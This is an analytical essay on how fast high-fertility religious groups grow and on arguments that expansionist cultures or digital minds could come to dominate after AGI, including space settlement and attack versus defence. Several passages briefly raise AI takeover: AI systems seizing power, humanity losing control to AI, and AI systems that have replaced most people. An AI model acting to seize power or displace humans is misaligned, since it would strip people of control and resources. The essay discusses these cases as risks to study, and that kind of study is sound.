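The Amish, a Christian group mostly of Swiss-German descent, are growing quickly even though they travel by horse and buggy and avoid much modern technology. This suggests that technology alone does not determine which communities grow. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their number at 421,200, up 32 percent since 2017. It attributes this growth to families averaging five or more children and to the 85 percent or more of children who join the church as adults. Very few outsiders join.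 In surveys, Amish women average just over six births each.

The Amish expand by buying land, so their neighbours lose land only if they choose to sell it. In the year to June 2026, the Amish founded 43 new settlements, often in search of cheap farmland or a quiet place to live, and no existing settlement dissolved. They are still only a little over one in a thousand Americans, so other Americans' share of the population has hardly changed.

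The Haredim are a much larger share of Israel's population. They live by strict religious rules, and many of the men study religious texts full time. Two recent counts differ mainly in how researchers decide who is Haredi. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) identifies Haredim in government records by where they live and which schools they attended, and counts 1.31 million, or 12.9 percent of Israelis. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) counts 1.45 million, or 14.3 percent.

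Both teams find that Haredi birth rates are high but falling. Regev and Miletzky report 6.2 births per woman in 2023, down from a peak of 7.3 in 2003, compared with 2.3 among other Jewish women. Cahaner and Malach give 6.5 for 2021 to 2023, down from 7.5 about two decades earlier. About 13.5 percent of young Haredim leave the community, which is close to the rate among the Amish. Regev and Miletzky estimate that births and deaths alone would increase the population by 3.85 percent a year, and that departures, minus the few people who join, reduce this to 3.45 percent.

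Cahaner and Malach's figures show that non-Haredi Jews (with a few smaller groups) fell from 70 to 65 percent of Israel's population between 2009 and 2025, although their number rose by more than 1.3 million. This is far from displacement, but a group whose share of the population grows can also gain power over the rules that everyone lives under. The two main Haredi parties won 8.2 percent of the vote in 1992 and 14.1 percent in 2022. The state's support for religious students and their exemption from military service are among the most bitter issues in Israeli politics.

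The larger society can also use its power to slow a minority's growth. The Hutterites, a Christian group related to the Amish, own property in common and live in farming colonies in Canada and the northern United States. When a colony gets too large, part of it moves to new land. From the 1940s to the early 1970s, the province of Alberta restricted how much land Hutterites could buy and where, because other farmers objected to the spread of the colonies. Israel's government has influenced Haredi growth less directly. Regev and Miletzky think cuts in child allowances may have contributed to the fall in births after 2003.

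### How far a projection moves

Each generation of such a community is larger than the last by a factor of roughly half the number of children per woman, since about half are girls, times the share of children who stay. For the Amish, six children per woman and 85 percent retention give 6/2 × 0.85 = 2.55. If a generation takes 27 years, the population doubles every 20 years, which matches Elizabethtown College's description of the Amish's long-run growth.

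The table applies this sum to the 421,200 Amish of 2026. It ignores converts and deaths in childhood, both of which are few.

| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Population in 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 times | 13.5 million |
| 6 | 60% | 1.80 times | 3.7 million |
| 4 | 85% | 1.70 times | 3.0 million |
| 4 | 60% | 1.20 times | 830,000 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.90 times | 285,000 |

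If nothing changed for a second century, there would be more than 430 million Amish in 2226, well above the present population of the United States. If women instead had four children and 60 percent of those children stayed Amish, there would be about 1.6 million. The size of the population depends almost entirely on whether present customs last for eight generations.

The published forecasts for the Haredim have the same problem over a much shorter period. Regev and Miletzky project 5.1 million Haredim in 2065, or 23 percent of Israelis, if births stay at 6.2 per woman, and 3.8 million, or 18 percent, if births average 5. Both figures are far below the 32 percent in the official forecast that planners had been using. The Israel Democracy Institute projects that the Haredim will be almost a quarter of the population by 2050, according to Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will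 be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*.

Israel's history shows that a group's birth rate isn't a fixed feature of its culture, so a high rate can't be assumed to last. From 1970 to 1978, Arab women in Israel had more children than Haredi women did, with a peak of 6.2 births each in 1973. A forecaster at the time could reasonably have expected Arab population growth to transform the country, but by 2022 Arab women had 2.6 births each. Haredi women had only 4.8 births each in 1955, and the number rose for almost fifty years as full-time religious study became the norm for Haredi men.

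### Whether high birth rates last

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that communities like these will eventually reverse the decline of religion in rich countries. Secular people have too few children to replace themselves, while strict religious groups have many and keep most of them in the faith. He expected the effect to become visible around the middle of this century. On this view, a growing secular majority could persist only if it kept recruiting the children of religious parents.

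The Amish fit the argument well so far. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, they grew from about 5,000 people in 1920 to about 280,000 in 2013, although members were free to leave and many did. Retention seems to have improved over the twentieth century. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* cites a case study in which the rate rose from the upper 70s to 90 percent between the 1930s and 2000.

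There is also reason to think that high birth rates could recover after a fall. *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio* finds that, among women aged 45 and over in five Amish groups, the more conservative the group, the more children they had had. The average was 5.76 in the most progressive group and 10.42 in the most conservative. If these two groups kept the same share of their children, the size of the conservative group relative to the progressive one would grow by a factor of 1.8 each generation. Even if births fell in every group, the average for all Amish could stay high or rise as the conservative groups made up a larger share of the population. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, apply this reasoning to all of humanity.

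But births can also fall throughout a community, including among its most committed members. Until the middle of the twentieth century Hutterite women had more than ten children each, among the highest rates ever recorded. The birth rate in Alberta's colonies then fell from 45.9 per thousand people in 1950 to 38.4 in 1971, as Hutterites married later and more of them stayed single. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that Hutterites now have smaller families than the Amish and are growing more slowly. One possible reason it mentions, unrelated to belief, is that colonies build housing to a standard plan, so a couple can't just add a room.

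Hutterite births fell even though few communities are better placed to pass on a norm of large families, since Hutterites live in colonies, work together and share their property. Circumstances seem to affect Amish births too. In Holmes County, women in Old Order farming families had 6.88 children, compared with 5.90 in Old Order families that did not farm, so births may fall as land gets scarce and more people take other work. *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson, 2025) finds that the number of children Amish couples have is also related to their neighbours' attitudes.

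Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, answer Kaufmann, Collins and Page on two grounds. The first is that births are falling in high-fertility groups almost everywhere. The number of children women had had by age 30 declined in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they studied. It also declined in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city. If the highest-fertility group of the future has fewer than about two children per woman, the world's population will shrink even if that group comes to make up all of it.

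Their other argument is mathematical. Let F be the number of daughters that a woman in the high-fertility group has on average, and p the probability that a daughter has the same kind of family as her mother. If no outsiders join, the group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

A group can therefore have births above replacement, pass on its customs to most of its children, and still decline. In the paper's example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and other women have 0.33. Four-fifths of the high-fertility women's daughters become high-fertility themselves, as do a quarter of the other women's daughters. In the long run, the total population falls by about 1.3 percent a generation.

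This shows that inheriting high fertility does not guarantee long-run growth, but it is less damaging to Kaufmann's argument than it might seem. For the Amish, p × F is about 2.55, far above the threshold. At 85 percent retention, births would have to fall below about 2.4 per woman before the Amish began to shrink, and at six births each, two-thirds of the children would have to leave. The example also concerns the population's size, whereas Kaufmann is mainly interested in its composition. With Arenberg's numbers, high-fertility women end up as about three-quarters of the shrinking total, and the other group survives only because people leave the high-fertility group and join it. This limit on the high-fertility group's share would be weaker for communities of AI systems if their values could be copied exactly.

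Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, are more optimistic about total population. In their model, groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the whole population grows again. But the projected US population rises if they divide Americans by religion and falls if they divide them by race. Much of this difference seems to come from the data. The fertility figures for religious groups describe women who have finished having children, many of whom started decades ago, while those for racial groups come from 2023, after births had fallen.

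Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but the share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. People left religion faster than the extra births could replace them. Arenberg and colleagues report that the gap in births persisted, because women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s among both the religious and the non-religious.

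## Arguments that competition after AGI would favour expansion

The Amish and the Haredim are gaining on their neighbours slowly, and a fall in births or a rise in departures could stop them. Writers who expect expansionist cultures to win after AGI are thinking about far longer periods, in which small differences have time to compound. Their inference has four premises:

1. Some communities will expand more than others.
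2. They will pass this tendency on to their successors.
3. Expanding will win them resources that other communities need or would have used.
4. No government, agreement or defence will stop them.

If all of these hold for long enough, the most expansionist communities end up with nearly everything.

Communities will probably differ in how much they seek to expand, and one expansionist community is enough for expansion to win out, because even a tiny group eventually outnumbers everyone else if it keeps growing faster. It is less certain that later generations will inherit the drive to expand, since even the Hutterites stopped having very large families.

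The premise about resources covers both settling empty land, which reduces only the neighbours' share of land, and settling land where the neighbours already live, which takes away their livelihood. Farmers and settlers mostly moved onto inhabited land, but arguments about the far future often concern places where nobody lives.

Most of the dispute is about whether anything would stop groups from expanding. The Amish have to buy land because a state protects their neighbours' property, whereas New Zealand's government changed the rules in settlers' favour. Assadi asks what could restrain competition worldwide.

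### Farming as a change that nobody chose

Assadi's main historical example is farming, which he says spread because farmers' larger numbers helped them win fights with foragers over land, even though early farmers were less healthy. He thinks most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the foragers' way of life, but nobody could organise a worldwide choice with Stone Age technology. He disagrees with Jared Diamond, who once called farming humanity's worst mistake, and says it wasn't really a mistake because no one chose it for humanity.

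The evidence from Europe supports Assadi's argument only in part. Archaeologists know little about how often farmers fought foragers, and the health of early farmers varied more than Assadi suggests. Some foragers did choose, such as those of the Rhine-Meuse wetlands, who took up a little farming and kept their land. But Assadi's main point still holds, because thousands of families can each make a sensible decision about their own fields and together produce an outcome that none of them intended.

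Assadi calls the future equivalent an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The outcome must differ lastingly and considerably from what the most powerful actors would have picked before the competition began, but it doesn't have to be bad. Assadi excludes compromises that leave everyone partly satisfied and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections. He also sets aside human extinction, although a failure to cooperate could cause it.

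In an evolutionary future, the winners could be minds that spread because they are useful, whether or not they want to expand. In one of Assadi's scenarios, digital minds do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. The best workers multiply, and over many rounds of copying and modification the minds lose whatever doesn't help them work, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme version that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they lose consciousness.

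Another of his scenarios is closer to the inference about expansionist cultures. In it, communities settle space without coordinating, and those that spend resources on anything except reproducing and claiming more territory gradually lose out to those that don't.

Many countries today keep practices that seem to hold them back, which makes this argument hard to believe. Assadi gives the example of heavy nuclear power regulation. He suspects that countries can keep such practices only temporarily, for two reasons. First, income per person is now far above subsistence, but if fixed resources can yield only limited wealth, growth must eventually end, and population could then rise until nobody has much to spare. Second, technology now changes so quickly that no set of customs has long to spread before conditions change again. If technology stopped improving, competition would have more time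 to work.

The argument about income assumes that populations will start growing again, which is uncertain while birth rates are falling almost everywhere. It would be stronger if people could make digital minds as cheaply as they now copy software.

Competition could then shape the future permanently in two ways. One set of practices might remain the most advantageous forever. Or competition might change what people and digital minds want, so that whoever eventually gets to choose the future chooses something earlier generations would have rejected.

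### Three ways to prevent an evolutionary future

According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban unpopular practices that give their users an advantage. The largest political units have grown over time, from bands of relatives to superpowers, though no state has ruled the whole world. States might give up their power to a world government voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest if its economy grew much faster than the others. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain went from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to perhaps 95. But the government would also have to last, and even a million years is a small part of the time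 Earth could still support life.

Independent parties can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Countries have likewise agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

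Agreements between rivals often fail because neither side can prove how strong it is or guarantee how it will behave in the future. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed land 60 to 40. The weaker country still can't be sure its rival won't use the new land to grow stronger and demand the rest. The Cherokee had this problem with the United States, whose guarantees lasted only until settlers wanted more land.

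Assadi thinks technology might help countries keep treaties. They could deposit money that they would forfeit for breaking a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. As a reason for doubt, he cites a 2015 programming contest that asked for software that would pass fake nuclear warheads while appearing to check them honestly. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material in it. Some writers expect AGI systems to cooperate easily by showing each other their code, but Assadi replies that if the systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier to read than a human brain.

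If defence is much easier than attack, a community can ignore how fast others grow, because they can't take what it has. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, as a possible precedent. Foragers there kept their way of life partly because farmers did not yet have ships that could reach them. Distance might protect communities in space in a similar way.

### A lower bound on the probability

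If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability can't be lower than the probability that they all fail. Assadi writes this as a product, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | no world government or strong coordination)

Assadi doesn't put numbers into the formula, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that no world government will form, a 50 percent chance that coordination then fails, and a 40 percent chance that defenders then have no strong advantage. The bound is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 percent. Assadi also multiplies by the chance that humanity doesn't first die out or lose control to AI systems. If that chance is 80 percent, the result is 9.6 percent.

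The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. Countries that have failed to form a government may distrust each other, so coordination is probably less likely in that case than in general. If the chance that coordination fails is 70 percent instead of 50, the first figure rises from 12 to about 17 percent.

Assadi aims to show that people need very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. That is true for someone who relies on only one of the three conditions, but less so for someone who has moderate faith in all of them. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding when the ones before it have failed, the bound is only 0.8 percent. The danger could still be high, though, because the formula leaves out some possibilities, such as a world government that forms and then fails to restrain competition.

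The calculation also starts by assuming that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If competition sometimes leads where people wanted to go anyway, that assumption is wrong and the product could be too high. The product isn't a lower bound on the chance that expansionist cultures dominate either, because hard-working digital minds might win instead.

Assadi describes most of his specific claims as very speculative. He is also cautious about remedies, because a world government might become a tyranny with no outside world to compare it with. Deliberate attempts to stop competition may also not achieve much if it shapes history as strongly as he fears.

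### The race to settle space

The version of the argument about space owes a lot to the economist Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he tried to predict how colonists would behave without knowing what they would want. In his model, "seeds" travel to a star and grow into a colony, which then launches seeds towards more distant stars. Colonists may have many different goals, but only those that sustain the highest average speed stay near the front. To predict how long frontier colonists stay at a star, or how many seeds they send out, one can therefore look for the choices that keep them near the front.

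The time colonists spend at each star before moving on can greatly affect how fast they expand. In a hypothetical example, stars are 10 light years apart and all ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. One group of colonists spends 100 years at each star before its ships leave, and another spends 300 years building somewhere pleasant to live. After 12,000 years, the first group has advanced 600 light years and the second 300. Every star farther along the second group's route has by then been claimed.

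*The Great Filter*, another of Hanson's essays, argues that colonists who travel slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to reproduce become outnumbered, so the survivors may take growing risks to be first. It credits related ideas to work from 1979 and 1990.

In the earlier abstract of his paper, Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled star systems. If a government could reserve stars for slower colonists, or charge for claiming them, speed would be much less of an advantage.

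When Hanson announced the paper on a mailing list, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed would apply only at borders, so the interior of each region might remain fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that it would stay untouched for long but agreed that someone would have to work out a model. Most settled stars are behind the frontier. In a sphere with a radius of 600 light years, the outermost 10 light years contain only about 5 percent of the volume. If interior communities can keep what they have, the fastest colonists may control the frontier but not everything behind it.

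Selection also needs many generations to work. Hanson's colonists make short trips, whereas *Space races* describes a model of long-range settlement with few generations, in which competition might lead to different strategies. If one type of colony founds 10 percent more new colonies than another at each step, its numbers grow about 300 times as much as the other's over 60 steps, but only 1.3 times as much over three. After so few steps, what the first colonists happened to want still matters a great deal.

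Hanson (2008) says that the mix of "personalities" among the colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but coordination on any larger scale is rare. Hanson's prediction of a ruthless frontier is therefore conditional, like Assadi's, and the two largely agree about what could prevent it.

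### Races that nobody wants and races that somebody does

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that writers on this subject often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries might build huge arsenals when both would rather have small ones, or several civilisations might burn most of their resources in a race across space when they would all prefer to go slower and keep more. An agreement might be hard to reach, but it would solve this problem because nobody wants the race for its own sake.

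In the other problem, some civilisations want the race. Carlsmith describes "locust-like" values, whose holders want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. They wouldn't see a slower race as an improvement, so other civilisations can't win them over by offering one, and it is pointless to show restraint in the hope that they will do the same.

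Few of the expansionist societies in the historical cases were like this. Nuer families wanted cattle for weddings, and settlers in New Zealand wanted farms. People who want land for a purpose might accept something else that serves it equally well, so at least some of those conflicts were open to bargaining. The conflicts often ended in dispossession anyway, because the stronger side could get more by force than by keeping an agreement.

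Carlsmith expects some pressure towards locust-like values even if nobody starts with them. Someone who loves growth for its own sake may pursue it more single-mindedly than someone who needs it for another purpose, so competition could favour people who come to value growth for itself, even if they first wanted it for something else.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

A common answer to the worry about expansionists is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. The name comes from a mathematical proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses. If there were one, the first player could "steal" it by making any opening move and then playing as if they were second, because an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it.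 Both players would then win, which is impossible.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applies similar reasoning to AI, using an argument he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose that AI systems whose goals conflict with ours control 1 percent of the world's resources, and that people control the rest, divided into 99 groups with 1 percent each. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI systems are, none of the 100 parties has any reason to do better than the others. Each should expect to end up with 1 percent, so people as a whole should expect to keep 99 percent.

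The same reasoning could apply to communities. Assadi describes groups that compete as hard as everyone else until they are safe, and only then start to live as they wish. A community that values art or leisure could spend thousands of years settling new stars and enjoy the results afterwards. Expansionists would then have no advantage over patient communities with other goals, but everyone would have to behave like an expansionist for a very long time.

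Communities that could copy the strategy might not want to. People who want to stay few in number, or to leave other planets untouched, can't copy it without giving up what they were trying to protect, so they can take little comfort from the assumption.

Taylor's symmetry assumption also protects people's share of resources but not the total. If the 100 parties use up half of all resources competing, people still get 99 percent of what remains. Preventing that loss would require an agreement, so coordination is still necessary even under this assumption.

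Taylor's argument requires everyone to be equally effective, which history suggests may not be the case. Māori copied much of what the settlers had, including muskets, pigs and potatoes, but they couldn't copy Britain's population or its ships. The argument allows for unequal starting points, because a party with fewer resources should expect a smaller share, but not for a party that gets more from each unit of its resources than others do.

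Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail in important ways. Locusts are his most worrying case. If burning a galaxy does give them a lead, people who want to live in that galaxy can't copy the move without destroying what they want. He also lists less exotic advantages that a competitor might have:

- a willingness to lie, steal or kill
- indifference to the suffering or tyranny that an effective strategy might involve
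- no fragile human bodies to protect
- less concern about whether its successors share its values
- ideas that spread more easily, whatever their merits
- a habit of acting without stopping to reflect

When Carlsmith presented these ideas in a talk, an audience member objected that such failures could hurt bad values as well as good ones, since a cruel regime might also have rules that limit it. Carlsmith agreed that he had made his argument easier by choosing which competitor good values would face. The assumption holds completely only if no possible set of values has any advantage over good ones, which would be surprising. But real competition would include only some possible values, and locusts might not be among them.

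Wanting something other than growth doesn't by itself make a community lose, but a community may lose if it refuses to postpone what it wants, or if winning requires acts it considers wrong. Many communities that people would like to see in the future have commitments that rule out such delays or acts.

### How bad a world of locusts would be

Carlsmith takes seriously the view, which writers often assume, that unrestricted competition would eventually remove everything people care about, but he thinks it may be too bleak. "Locusts", meaning agents that care only about expanding, would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious. Competition might also produce a changing variety of ways of life instead of endless copies of one.

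Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and kindness. Cooperation between equals can be useful, but competition gives the strong little reason to care for the weak, and locusts might still fight wars. He came to regret the word "locust" because it suggests a pest and biases the question. He still thinks such a world could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough for people not to just let it happen.

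Preventing it could require an alarming amount of control. Authorities might have to forbid anyone to create minds with locust-like values, or limit reproduction, weapons and settlement in space. They would have to notice dangerous values before their holders became powerful, and keep doing so as their own institutions changed. Carlsmith isn't sure this is possible. Even if it is, the authorities might become totalitarian, or keep the world from learning anything new. Despite these risks, he concludes that the best futures probably need considerable constraints on competition, at least on locust-like values.

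How much control is needed depends on whether the parties want to race. If they all dislike the race, a treaty that limits how fast everyone settles space would be enough, because each member would have a reason to keep it and to report cheating. Locusts would break the treaty whenever they could, so the others would need to watch and overpower them.

### Whether values converge or parties bargain

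Expansionists would need little restraint if everyone came to want much the same thing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that most people with power will come to both understand what makes a future good and want to bring such a future about.

People already agree on a lot, including the value of health and wealth, but that agreement may not last once they have plenty of both, because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal. For example, someone who wants the most intense pleasure and someone who wants people to get what they prefer both favour curing diseases today. With far more advanced technology, they could try to create lives that look nothing alike. Forethought compares people to walkers who have all gone 10 metres from the same spot and are still close together, but may not be after 100 miles.

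Some people expect values to keep becoming more liberal, as they have in much of the world, but Forethought replies that people shaped by this history will naturally see it as progress. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, and that advantage would disappear after AGI if human labour lost its economic value. Some people may have changed their views under pressure. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

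AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and weak reasoning, but people might ignore advice that conflicts with what they already want. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes, yet they give away around $50 billion.

People can't easily rely on moral philosophy to avoid competition after AGI. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't any, people who start with different values have little reason to converge on the same ones.

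Forethought also considers whether growth might favour good values, by the same reasoning that suggests it favours expansionist cultures. People who care about future generations may save more and have more children than people who care mainly about themselves, so over time they could own more of the world. But patience can serve selfish or mistaken goals equally well, and the most important decisions may come before patient people have increased their share by much.

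Forethought lists evolutionary forces among the things that could stop a society from acting on a moral view even if nearly all its members share it. Early farmers and foragers may have had similar hopes for their children, but sharing those hopes would not have given them a way to control how farming spread.

Forethought puts more hope in trade. A collector who badly wants Roman coins can buy most of them with a small part of the world's money, because most owners would rather have the money. People with different moral views could make similar bargains. In one of Forethought's examples, most of society wants a pleasant but fairly ordinary utopia, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the smaller group takes every other reachable galaxy, so each gets nearly everything it wants.

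In this example, the group that wants more ends up with almost the whole universe, as the inference about expansionist cultures predicts, yet nobody has lost anything they wanted. Communities that are content with what they have may be the easiest partners for expansionists, because they ask for so little. The tiny share of the universe that such a community holds is a poor measure of how well it has done.

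But a bargain that gives expansionists the other galaxies and leaves the Milky Way to others has to be enforced. The expansionists would soon be far stronger than the people in the Milky Way, who would be relying on an old promise, as the Cherokee were when Georgia claimed their land. Trade is a good answer to the worry that groups differ in their appetite for expansion if the weaker party has an effective court or defence. Without one, trade doesn't refute the premise that nothing will stop the expansionists.

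### Two other uses of the colonial cases

Some writers compare AI to the settlers and all of humanity to the Māori or the Cherokee. This argument requires one side to be much stronger and to want what the other has. Unlike the argument about competing communities, it doesn't require communities to differ in their taste for expansion or to pass it on. The most relevant evidence is how settlers used their numbers, weapons and laws, regardless of their customs about family size.

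The two arguments can even support opposite conclusions. In Assadi's calculation, a greater chance that AI systems seize power lowers the chance of an evolutionary future, because a takeover would end the competition first. Carlsmith makes a related distinction between human labour and human values. He is confident that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI, but human values could still do well if capable AI systems worked on people's behalf.

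Others have used the colonial cases to argue about what is right. In 2026 an essay on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers defended the colonisation of North America as worth its terrible cost, because it led to the United States and American democracy. The author had earlier warned that people should not gain more power than they can protect from corruption, and was testing that warning against a hard case. They accepted that settlers had committed atrocities and that it might have been better to stop them. But they didn't see how a comparably good society could have arisen unless the new nation took control of the land, and thought that people who objected should have tried to reform the project, not end it.

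Critics argued that American freedom did not require slavery or the removal of the Cherokee, because both worked against it. Democratic ideas also had roots in Europe, and perhaps among Native nations, so democracy might have spread without the conquest. Another critic objected to choosing a case that had turned out well. Early Soviet communists also did terrible things for the sake of high ideals, and the people who tried to stop them look wise today.

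The author replied that many of the evils were just evils, and that one could oppose them and still want the country to exist. They said the survival of slavery would have changed the verdict. They were also inclined to say that it would not have been worth it if settlers had violently killed all the people who in fact died of smallpox.

The critics seem to have the stronger case about causes, because the essay needed to show that the good results depended on taking the land, and it mostly assumed this. The author had a fair point that societies can be compared, for instance by asking people which one they would move to. But a society can be a good place to live even if founding it was wrong. One critic pointed out that if someone murdered every unhappy person, the survivors might all be happy.

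Neither side disputed that the settlers had won, and their dispute doesn't bear on whether expansionist communities would win after AGI. Assadi separates that question from the moral one by defining an evolutionary future without saying whether it would be good. The winners' approval wouldn't settle the moral question either. One critic imagined AI systems that have replaced most of humanity holding a poll on whether their society should exist. Trillions of them vote yes, and the people they replaced have almost no votes.

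## Whether the conditions behind past displacement would recur after AGI

The historical cases are evidence about competition after AGI only if the causes of displacement would still operate. Farmers and settlers needed land that other people were using, they could take it or crowd the others off it, and rules did little to stop them. Expansionist norms also matter only if a community that holds them multiplies faster than its neighbours and passes them on. AGI could change all of these conditions, some in favour of expansion and some against it.

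### Resources that other people need

Communities after AGI would at first share one planet, so they would compete for resources already in use, as farmers and settlers did. A community that wanted a billion digital workers would need power stations, metals and sites for its computers, and its neighbours would have uses for all of these.

Nearly everything beyond Earth is unoccupied. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Even within the solar system, the Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A community could collect some of this energy with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar panels orbiting the Sun.

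A rush for unclaimed resources can shrink a community's share of the total without taking anything from it. Suppose two communities each use 100 units of energy, and one builds panels in space that collect another 9,800. It now has 99 percent of the total, and the other's share has fallen from 50 percent to 1 percent. But the second community still has its 100 units, whereas Māori's share of New Zealand's land fell because they lost land they already held.

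The loss of share could still lead to dispossession later. Forethought warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by outgrowing the others, and then dominate them without fighting.

A small lead might be enough, because a Dyson swarm's construction speeds up as its panels power the mines that supply material for more panels. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which miners extract 99 percent of the material in the last four years of a 31-year project. By the essay's estimate, a rival who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had started with $500 million.

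One reader replied that nobody with the technology would wait that long, since a year's delay would be like a country deciding not to grow its economy for a century. If so, several parties might start building at almost the same time and share the Sun's energy. Another reader suspected that one power could already have outgrown the rest on Earth. The essay describes its estimate of 20 to 60 years to build a full swarm as a subjective opinion.

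Sunlight could also become contested once people began to use it. Panels close to the Sun shade the ones behind them, so rivals might race to build closer in until their panels overheated. A complete swarm of panels inside Earth's orbit could darken Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so the builders could leave a gap and lose almost none of the light, but they would do so only if they cared enough or if someone could force them to.

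Current law would hardly slow such a race. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* notes that building a Dyson swarm is legal, and that American law and the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, allow companies to mine asteroids.

Other star systems might be claimed too quickly for differences in growth to compound. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to the other galaxies within reach. If the first wave of spacecraft claimed everything, shares would depend mostly on who was ahead when it left. A community that planned to have the most descendants over the next thousand years could find that everything was already taken.

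### Power to take what others hold

Settlers had the numbers and weapons to take defended land, and disease had often weakened the defenders first. Of these advantages, disease is probably the least likely to recur by accident. Forethought expects advanced technology to make natural threats such as epidemics manageable, though it also expects new biological weapons that people could use deliberately.

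Whether attackers would keep their other advantages depends on the balance between attack and defence. Defence is dominant when holding territory takes much less effort and far fewer resources than conquering it. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that between two star systems with Dyson swarms, defence would take about a fifth of the resources that attack takes, and possibly only a twentieth. If it took a fifth, a defender could hold off an attacker who used the whole output of a similar star by using a fifth of its own star's output.

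The essay gives several reasons for this. A cloud of debris around a star system would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest. Defenders could repair damage with nearby materials, while an attacker 100 light years away would wait a century to learn whether its beam had hit anything. An attacker who wanted the star's energy would also have to occupy the system afterwards and keep out any survivors waiting outside it.

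However, such an advantage protects a community only until its neighbour grows enough to overcome it. With a five-to-one advantage, a community with one star can hold off an attacker with up to five similar stars. If the neighbour started with equal resources and grew by 2 percent a year while the first community stood still, it would pass that limit in about 81 years. A 20-to-one advantage would last only about 151 years. These calculations assume that the attacker can use all its resources at once, which would be difficult if they were spread over many light years.

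Distance might protect a defender much better between galaxies than within one. Rob Wiblin's *War in Space* presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. A laser beam would arrive without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But the attackers would see each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach it. They could still hit stars and planets, whose movements are predictable, but a habitat that changed course at random could be almost anywhere by the time the beam arrived.

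Missiles could steer towards a moving target, but they would be slower than light. If the defenders saw the launch of a missile travelling at 90 percent of light speed, they would have up to about 250,000 years' warning. They could make it miss with a slight push, which would take far less energy than launching it. Invasion ships would have to slow down for thousands of years in full view of the defenders.

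Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Even a civilisation that cared only about producing as much as possible would do better to use its own galaxy than to attack another. The exception is an attacker that values the other side's destruction for its own sake.

This applies only to defenders who have prepared by scattering into moving habitats and giving up the large fixed structures that use a star's energy most efficiently. Communities on Earth or around the Sun would be much easier targets. If an attacker fired at them from the nearest other star, about four light years away, its information would be only about eight years out of date when the beam arrived. Within the solar system, the delay would be minutes or hours.

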